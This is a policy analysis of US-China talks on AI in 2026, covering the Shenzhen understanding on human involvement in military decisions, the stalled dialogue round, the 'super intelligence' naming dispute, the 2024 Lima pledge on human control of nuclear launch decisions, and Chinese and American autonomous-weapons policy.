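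The leaders' meeting produced less on testing than the speech had suggested, and more on military affairs. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account was more general. According to Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version did not mention specific limits on military systems.

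Trump had become more willing to talk about rules than he had been in September. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump added that he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He specified none of these rules, and no published text contains them.

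Bessent and He, the two officials responsible for the AI dialogue, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Bessent had told CNBC in September that he expected senior officials to discuss AI there. The presidents' remarks may have replaced that session, but they could not settle how to compare safety tests or who would respond to an alert.

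### The round due in November

On 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave another date, stating that the two sides had formally confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It said their teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics in online and in-person meetings as part of the trade consultations. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month.

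As of 4 December, there was no public confirmation that the meeting had taken place, no readout or report of its results, and no explanation of any postponement. On 3 December, The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

The lack of a readout is fairly strong evidence that no formal session took place, because the Commerce Ministry publicised another meeting in the same trade channel that week. The channel's working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry described the talks the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). It would be odd to publicise a meeting on farm products and hide the first scheduled round of a dialogue that both presidents had announced. The date, 27 November, was also awkward for the Americans because it was the day after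 Thanksgiving. The two sides may still have held a quiet technical call or a preparatory meeting, and they may have decided to save any results for the next summit.

That summit is the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi would meet for the fourth time in 2026. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and meet him there. If the November round was postponed, Miami is the obvious place to set a new date.

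Relations have not been friendly in the weeks before Miami. The United States warned its companies that doing business in China had become riskier, citing six Chinese decrees issued in April, according to Mediafax's *SUA, aviz împotriva comerțului cu China*. On 4 December, China's Foreign Ministry accused countries that abuse export controls of building a "technological iron curtain" (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). The same day, He Lifeng met the head of the Eurasia Group, an American consultancy. In 24 Chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър*, he speaks of continuing the trade consultations and does not mention AI.

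### What the trade channel gains and risks

The main argument for the trade channel is the seniority of its leaders. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body of about two dozen people, while Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, ran a single department of the Foreign Ministry. Bessent also has more influence with his president than the American officials in Geneva had with theirs. A message the two men agree on is likely to reach both presidents quickly. Within a week, they had outlined an incident channel for a summit, while the diplomats had needed six months to arrange a single meeting in 2024.

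Bessent and He also meet often to discuss tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths, so a dispute over AI alone need not end their contact. But regular meetings on trade do not seem to guarantee regular meetings on AI. There is no evidence that the AI officials kept to their schedule in November, although the farm officials did.

The arrangement may ease the problem that arose in Geneva, where discussion of chips dominated a meeting about safety. In New York the Americans could keep export controls out of the AI discussion while the two delegations spent hours on other economic disputes. Chinese negotiators now have a better place to complain about chips, in front of officials who handle trade.

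The danger is that Trump and Xi will trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips. This was tempting in the autumn because the tariff truce was due to expire in November, the same month as the next AI round. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. There is no public evidence that either side has made AI talks conditional on tariffs or chips. If the 27 November meeting did fall through, Chinese anger over the new chip rules and poor preparation would both be plausible explanations.

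A shortage of technical staff is a more immediate weakness. The officials named in press reports of the New York session work on finance and trade. Comparing safety tests would require people who run them, and the American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had differed with Bessent over chip restrictions. China's internet regulator and its industry and science ministries, which all sent officials to Geneva, would also have to take part. He Lifeng has the rank to summon the Chinese agencies, but Bessent would need help from Lutnick or the president to involve the American centre. Even the incident channel needs specialists. At a forum in Hong Kong reported on 3 December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the two governments should first align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must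 report.

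## What Washington and Beijing each want from the talks

American officials have mostly wanted China's help in containing specific dangers from AI. Chinese officials agree about many of those dangers, but they also want to settle who writes the world's rules for AI and which countries get to use the technology.

### The American agenda

In 2024, Biden's officials wanted to compare how the two governments managed the risks of the most advanced models and to confront Beijing over Chinese misuse of AI. Their readout from the Geneva talks did not define misuse, but earlier sanctions suggest part of what they meant. In December 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company, saying its software could identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom China has detained in large numbers. That charge and the American complaints about China's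 armed forces and security services were accusations against the Chinese state, which left little room for a joint project.

Under Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken mainly about dangers from outside both governments. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a review from Fudan University's AI governance centre, collects his remarks from that week. By late September, according to The Express Tribune, his list of subjects included AI agents that no one can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In November he added testing models before release.

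Washington also wants to protect American technology. Shortly before the May summit, the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda in September, alongside the risks of frontier models. The terms on AI that the two governments published after that summit do not mention intellectual property.

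Trump has set limits on what the talks can produce. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. In the same speech, quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed very careful management.

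Trump's speech and Bessent's list can be reconciled. If one government warns the other about an escaped agent, or explains how it tests models, each still writes its own rules, whereas an international regulator might one day set rules for American companies. The administration appears to object to rules that other countries help write, rather than to all global norms. In May, according to Fudan University's review, Bessent spoke of building American practices and values into AI models and then spreading them to other countries.

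Bessent also said that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", and that keeping that lead was "of utmost importance".

### The Chinese agenda

Xi presents AI as something all countries should share. At the APEC summit in South Korea in November 2025, he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which he said could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Premier Li Qiang had proposed the body that July at an AI conference in Shanghai, and Chinese officials have said the city could host it, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. A year later in Shenzhen, the day before Trump's speech against globalist regulation, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit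 with Trump*.

China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation offered to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and common standards, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). In September 2026, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said a central role for the UN would make governance "fairer and more equitable". The UN also suits China because every member has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries that want access to AI more than they want limits on it.

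China offers developing countries training, infrastructure and cheap models. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, it announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing ones. Its diplomats can then argue that Beijing is spreading the technology while Washington restricts it. This argument also supports China's demand for relief from American chip controls.

The same position leads Beijing to oppose exclusive groupings. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, China objects to countries forming blocs that hold back AI development elsewhere. US administrations of both parties have since formed groups without China. The Biden administration launched a network of AI safety institutes with allies and partners in November 2024. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan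 and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Washington presents the arrangement as cooperation among trusted suppliers, but Chinese officials could fairly call it the kind of bloc the 2023 initiative opposes.

China's documents also cover the loss of human control over AI, the danger that Americans found hardest to raise in Geneva. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Beijing released at the 2025 Shanghai conference, calls for systems to test and assess AI risks and for countries to share information about threats. Two months later, a Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework treats loss of control as a risk to prevent and warns that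 AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

These documents make it less likely that Beijing still regards runaway AI as an academic worry, if it ever did. Both came out more than a year after the Geneva meeting, so they do not contradict the American delegates' memory of it. They are also weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would concede, because the framework is guidance that companies can depart from and the action plan is a diplomatic proposal that covers many subjects besides safety. Xi gave the idea more weight at the White House in September, when he repeated in person that AI development must always remain "under human control".

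### What analysts think lies behind the agendas

Chinese commentators often suspect that Washington wants to talk because China is catching up. In July the state-run newspaper Global Times argued that Chinese open models had alarmed American laboratories, and that the United States was trying to preserve its advantage for as long as it could. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, thought Washington was using the talks to write global rules that would put other countries at a lasting disadvantage, and he attributed Trump's friendliness to the coming midterm elections. He predicted that the September talks would produce only a few "toothless" clauses on risk. The result was close to that, but two sincere and cautious governments would be equally likely to reach a weak agreement.

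The Fudan researchers are more hopeful. They think Bessent's emphasis on criminals and terrorists shifted the subject from military rivalry to a threat that both sides can agree on. They also infer that the United States has recognised China as a peer in AI, though "peer" is their word. Bessent called the two countries "the two AI superpowers", but he said in the same week that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

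Some analysts outside China suspect Beijing of stalling. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said the year's summits had met Xi's goal, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". He was speaking about the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan. It is hard to tell whether Beijing is stalling on AI, because Washington has not publicly proposed detailed terms that Beijing could delay.

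### A small test at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and had more than 120 sponsors. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, dealt with helping developing countries build their capacity in AI and had more than 140.

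Both texts connect AI with sustainable development, favour help for poorer countries, and leave out military uses. The Chinese resolution also calls for an open and "non-discriminatory" business environment. American diplomats accepted this wording, although Chinese diplomats can quote "non-discriminatory" when they criticise export controls.

They could do so because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. The resolutions did not require the United States to sell China chips or China to let anyone test its models. The episode is good evidence that the two governments can agree on general principles and that neither finds the other's favourite subject unacceptable, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept harder commitments. It also reflects the policy of the Biden administration, and Trump's has been much more hostile to international bodies that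 try to regulate AI.

### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"

The dispute over the technology's name began with Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced on 25 September that he and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI. Four days later Trump signed an executive order to replace the old term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Beijing has kept the old term, and on 28 September Guo still called the forum an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

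The choice of word could affect what the agreements cover. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Trump uses it for all AI, including today's chatbots. An "SI incident" in his sense is the same as the "AI-related incident" in the Chinese text. But under the researchers' definition, the new incident channel would cover almost nothing that has happened so far, and an official could cite that definition to avoid reporting an accident. The risk is small while everyone knows what Trump means, but it would grow if the text stayed in force after his presidency.

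A future agreement might also need the older meaning of "superintelligence." Some scientists want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until they know how to control it. If the American government uses the word for every AI system, negotiators will need another word for the systems they want to limit.

Prestige may also be a factor. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that Americans "just invented SI", and a Chinese official who adopted his term might seem to endorse the boast. The Chinese texts give no reason for keeping the old term.

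The two countries already tolerate a much more serious difference in wording. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses a verb that usually means "recognises". Both governments still rely on the communiqué, though they disagree about that sentence. An agreement on AI could work with two names for the technology if it also described, in ordinary words, the systems and events it covered.

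### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

In Cold War theory, strategic stability meant that neither nuclear power could gain by striking first. The US government began using the phrase for its relations with China in February 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026). In May the two leaders agreed on a longer version, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that in Chinese use the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. Liu compared the May readouts and found that China's use of the phrase also includes respect for its core interests, above all Taiwan.

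American wording has since moved towards China's and partly back. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". The September fact sheet added "respect" before those two words, matching the formula Guo used three days later. Yet on 10 November, The Straits Times reports, Bessent said he wanted a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". His speech does not override the fact sheet, but it suggests that Washington has adopted China's words without the meaning China gives them.

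After the Shenzhen meeting, China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but gave no details or date. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan scholar quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), said American handling of Taiwan "bears directly" on it.

The definition matters for AI because Guo has described the AI dialogue as part of building this relationship. If strategic stability means a lower risk of war, officials would have a greater need for their contacts on AI after a large US arms sale to Taiwan. If it means respect for core interests, the sale would damage the basis of the dialogue, and Beijing could justify suspending it. Such a suspension is possible but not yet Chinese policy, since China did not announce one for the AI dialogue when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan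 in 2024.

### Where the agendas meet

The two governments agree most readily on dangers that threaten both and that they can discuss without giving up technology or authority. They disagree most over who should make the rules and who should have the chips. Even where their aims overlap, they have not yet defined most of their terms.

| Subject | US aim | Chinese aim | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
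| AI incidents | Direct warnings of serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | Agreement to set up a channel, but no public definition of an incident |
| Loss of control | Protocols for AI agents that no one can control | AI always under human control | Broad in principle |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Keep dangerous cyber and biological capabilities from criminals and terrorists | Prevent AI from spreading knowledge of weapons | Broad on the danger, untested on the remedy |
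| Model testing | Exchange methods for testing models before release | Systems for testing and assessing risk, with wide international agreement | Partial; no common test |
| Military use | People involved in major military decisions, including nuclear use | Human control over AI, including over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Stated in both governments' 2024 readouts for nuclear use; otherwise partial and unwritten |
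| International rules | No "globalist" regulation; spread American practices | A central role for the UN and a new AI cooperation organisation | Very little |
| Developing countries | Support for capacity-building at the UN in 2024; little emphasis in the talks since | Access to AI, training and infrastructure | General principles only |
| Access to technology | Keep the American lead and stop distillation | Relief from chip controls and an end to exclusive groupings | None in public |

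## Human control over nuclear and other military decisions

The most precise commitment the United States and China have made on AI is one sentence about nuclear weapons, from November 2024. It keeps the decision to use them under human control but does not specify how much machines may do before and after that decision. Trump and Xi's unwritten understanding of November 2026 extends to military decisions in general.

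### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's main readout words this the same way, except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The Chinese affairs newsletter Pekingnology printed the two side by side in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024). A longer account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), uses "affirmed".

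The two governments also took a vaguer position on military AI in general. According to the American readout, the leaders stressed that they should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", a standard almost any weapons programme could meet. China's main readout omits this statement, but the Foreign Ministry's longer account includes it.

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. Both governments placed it in a passage about AI, so the intention is clear, but the wording would also cover simpler automation, such as a device that fired missiles whenever sensors detected nuclear explosions.

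In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that evening, Sullivan called the statement the first of its kind between the two countries and a good place to start. He did not believe anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he worried about "a long-term strategic risk" if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on nothing in either field. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he said he had no assurances.

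Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called Biden and Xi's statement "a big victory" for Biden. But Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, thought it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks.

### How China came to agree

The United States had already made a broader promise on its own. In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the main statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The US, Britain and France made a similar commitment in August 2022 in a paper for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). In June 2023 Sullivan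 suggested that other nuclear powers adopt such a rule for the "command, control and deployment" of their weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

Two months before Lima, China turned down a version of this rule at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul in September 2024. The summit's "Blueprint for Action", which the United States endorsed and China did not, called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. When a reporter in Lima asked whether Beijing had since changed its position, Sullivan replied that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left the reporter "to fill in the gaps".

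Differences between the two texts may partly explain the change. The Seoul blueprint covered the actions that lead up to a nuclear decision and those that carry it out, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China could therefore accept the Lima wording without promising anything about its early-warning systems or its communications with missile crews. The setting may also have mattered, since China was an equal party to the agreement between the two presidents in Lima but would have been one of dozens of signatories in Seoul. Neither government has explained why China accepted one text and not the other.

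Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, though he told PBS it took nearly a year. He cites two reasons for the slow pace: Chinese distrust of American proposals, and Russia's opposition to similar language in international bodies, which meant that by agreeing, Beijing would separate itself from Moscow.

Both governments have since kept to the principle, though separately. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for humans to bear ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control. In May 2026, the Trump administration told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This maintained the broad American policy of 2022, which China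 has never adopted.

### From the first warning to the launch

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a nuclear launch as the end of a process that runs through many linked systems, although people tend to picture it as one leader's choice. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

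If the United States came under missile attack, its satellites would detect the heat of the rising missiles, and radars would pick them up later in flight. Officers at a warning centre would assess whether the attack was real and where the missiles were heading. Senior commanders would then join the president on a call and present options, most of which planners had prepared long before. The president would choose one and prove his identity with a code. The Pentagon's command centre would send the order as a short encrypted message. Crews in submarines and missile silos would check the message against codes they hold, then launch their missiles.

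A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president who wanted to retaliate before it landed would have only minutes to decide. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks in other crises.

Much less is public about China's process. China has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and a country that only retaliates can, in principle, wait until it is sure an attack has happened. But the Pentagon has reported that China is building the satellites and radars needed to launch on warning, which would put Chinese leaders under the same time pressure.

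The Lima statement clearly covers only one of the six steps.

| Step | Does the Lima statement cover it? | What AI could do there without a clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | No | Decide which signals are worth reporting |
| Warning assessment | No | Estimate how likely it is that an attack is under way |
| Options | No | Rank the possible responses or leave some out |
| Order | Yes | Recommend a strike, as long as a person decides |
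| Transmission | Unclear | Check, route and send the order |
| Launch | Unclear | Carry out some or all of the crew's tasks after a human order |

The last two steps are unclear because software that passes on or carries out a president's order has not made the decision. An order given in advance is the harder case. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, once switched on, could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. If a government replaced those officers with software, a leader would have decided to turn the system on, perhaps weeks earlier, but nobody would decide to fire. The two governments could disagree about whether that was human control or a breach, and both could cite the Lima sentence.

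American policy is wider than the Lima statement because "informing and executing" covers the steps before and after the order. Congress chose narrower wording in the 2025 defence act. Its requirement for "positive human actions" applies to carrying out the president's decisions but does not mention the information behind them. RSIS's *AI NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* stresses that the Lima statement applies only to decisions, not to the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that connects leaders with sensors and forces.

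### How AI could shape a human decision

The early steps matter because a president can only judge the information that reaches him. In November 1979, live screens at the American warning centre showed a training scenario as a mass Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert. They could do so because the sensor data reached them separately from the false display. If an AI system merged every source into one assessment, officers might have no independent data to check it against, and they could hardly work out in a few minutes how the system had reached its conclusion.

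Shanahan expects people to trust such a system too much, which researchers call automation bias. He thinks this gets worse when time is short and the evidence is unclear, as in a nuclear crisis. Suppose a model estimated a 90 per cent chance that the other side was preparing to launch, the staff repeated that figure to the president, and he ordered a strike. A person would have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires. Having officers approve the assessment at each stage would also satisfy the broader American policy, but would not help much if they all relied on the same model.

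AI outside the nuclear system could also affect nuclear decisions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, according to Shanahan, and many more ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports on troop movements, and the summary might reach the president's advisers without any note of where it came from. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns that an enemy could use faked recordings of political or military leaders to mislead decision-makers.

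AI could also put pressure on leaders from outside the command system, even if humans still made every decision. Countries rely on missile submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike. If AI helped a rival track them reliably, the country that owns them might feel pushed to fire early in a crisis.

AI could also make false alarms less likely. Shanahan accepts that it may improve early warning and give leaders a clearer view of events and more time, but he concludes that the dangers of speeding up decisions or reducing human involvement probably outweigh these benefits. Whether they do depends on how militaries use the extra speed. Identifying a false alarm two minutes sooner is more useful if the president gets those two minutes than if planners shorten the time allowed for the decision.

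In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told a Senate subcommittee that March that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep AI subordinate to human authority. The distinction between direct and indirect use may therefore not last long. A commander could carry out Cotton's plan in full without using AI in the one step the Lima statement covers.

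### What the nuclear pledge is worth

Sullivan argues that the pledge was hard to obtain because with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" on serious security matters. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that the pledge was easy to make because hardly any reasonable person would want a machine to decide on nuclear war. The long negotiation and China's refusal in Seoul support his view, but they do not show that the pledge made anyone safer. China's concession was diplomatic, and neither country had to change a weapon or a war plan.

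Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word. Each can count the other's missile silos by satellite, but it cannot inspect the software in a command bunker that way. Even an inspector who could read the software would learn only what it did on the day of the inspection. Sullivan accepts that verification is harder for AI than for missiles.

The pledge may need less verification than most, however, because leaders have little reason to break it. A president who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would give up his power over them, and Xi has spent more than a decade tightening his personal control of the armed forces. But a government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might see automatic retaliation as protection, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Leaders would be most tempted to break the pledge in a severe crisis, and neither side could confirm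 that the other still honoured it.

The pledge is useful even though, as Sullivan admitted, no one was planning to automate a launch, because a practice is easier to rule out before anyone has built it. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a country is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. A public pledge gives the other side a reason to ask questions and gives officers at home a policy to cite if someone proposes automation. It also supports a wider norm. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have all made some commitment to human control, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, although the wording varies from country to country.

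Events since then have given less support to the claim that Lima was a foundation for later work. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were holding no active discussions on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

A better case for the pledge is that it concerns one of the few nuclear subjects China may be willing to discuss. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that although Beijing has refused to talk about its growing number of warheads, the two leaders could still share their views on how AI might cause nuclear escalation. They would need to have that kind of conversation before extending the pledge, for example by adding the automated "firebreaks" in command systems that the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends. The pledge is worth keeping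 for this reason, even though it has so far done very little to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

### Autonomous weapons

Neither country promises that a person will approve every non-nuclear attack. Pentagon terms from 2012 help to describe what each policy allows. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until a person has selected and authorised the target. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can choose and attack targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. In a fully autonomous system, no person authorises the targets or supervises the weapon.

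American policy allows all three arrangements. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. In most cases, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before developers build it and again before troops use it. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and lets officials waive the reviews for urgent military needs.

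China defines the weapons it opposes so narrowly that its position is less strict than it sounds. In April 2018, its delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. The delegation's position paper listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point during its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. Almost no army would want a weapon with all five features, and any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition.

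In a second paper, in 2022, China called weapons with those features unacceptable. It said acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous if they remained under human control and people could suspend them at any time. In American terms, this is a human "on the loop". When Chinese officials talk about keeping AI "under human control", they may therefore mean that someone can stop the machine, not that someone must approve its actions.

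The two governments have also moved away from the voluntary texts that other countries are signing. In 2023, both endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. In 2024, only the United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint. In February 2026, 35 countries signed the declaration at the third summit, in Spain, but the United States and China refused, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), an opinion article urging the two governments to negotiate limits on military AI. Their refusal fits Trump's opposition to international rules and China's preference for UN bodies, but it does not prove that either objected to the principle of human control.

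China has also not endorsed the main American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department launched it in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It recommends practices such as thorough testing, training for users, and the ability to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. Breaking Defense reported around the time of the Woodside summit that Washington preferred voluntary norms partly to fend off calls for stricter rules. Shanahan found that an early draft of the declaration contained the same broad sentence on nuclear weapons that later appeared in the Seoul blueprint, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

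Officers from the two armed forces could discuss these differences in their own meetings. By the time of the Lima summit, the two countries had resumed contacts between senior commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. The people in these meetings know how their forces use AI, unlike the diplomats who met in Geneva in 2024. Published accounts of the meetings deal mostly with Taiwan, the South China Sea and encounters between ships and aircraft, and neither government has announced a separate military discussion of AI. Military hotlines, by contrast, are for use once something has gone wrong.

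### The Shenzhen understanding

In his CNBC interview, quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that it should not "be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later summed up the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

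These are three different commitments. The first covers any military decision, and the second covers only major actions. The third covers only the launch of major operations, which could leave everything after the launch to machines. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and probably did not intend the distinctions, but there is no written text to consult.

China's readout, as summarised in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, refers only to preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and does not mention military decisions. Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington using almost the same words. Xi had already used the phrase about human control in September.

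Xi may well have agreed to something like what Bessent described. It would fit China's 2025 white paper, and there is no public record of Beijing denying it. But the evidence is much weaker than for the Lima statement, in which the two governments published the same commitment in nearly the same words. The official who announced the Shenzhen understanding has no authority over the armed forces that would have to follow it. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

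The understanding does not seem to have slowed either country's military plans. Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. On 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed.

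### What "major" and "involved" could mean

Suppose war has broken out over Taiwan, and an American commander sends 60 drones to destroy air-defence radars along part of the Chinese coast. She approves the area, the time and the types of target. Chinese jamming soon cuts the radio link, so software on each drone picks which radar to hit. One of the radars is next to launchers for missiles that can carry nuclear warheads.

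Read narrowly, "major" covers only the decision to start the war or a large campaign. Leaders in Washington made that decision, and the raid is a small part of carrying it out. A broader reading would include any attack that might lead to a much bigger conflict. The strike beside the missile launchers would then count as major, even with a single drone, because Beijing might mistake it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The commander may not have known the launchers were there, and the software may not have detected them.

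"Involved" can be read just as broadly. The commander was involved in the sense that she ordered the raid and set its limits. If "involved" means that a person must be able to stop the attack, as China's 2022 paper requires for acceptable weapons, the raid met that standard until the jamming began. If it means that a person must approve each target, the raid never met the standard.

The broad readings would constrain both armed forces. A main reason to build drones that choose their own targets is that jamming can cut drones off from their operators. A rule that a person must approve every target would ground those drones or make them useless once they lost contact. Unless the two governments agree on more precise terms, each will therefore probably read the understanding narrowly for its own weapons, and may be tempted to read it broadly when accusing the other.

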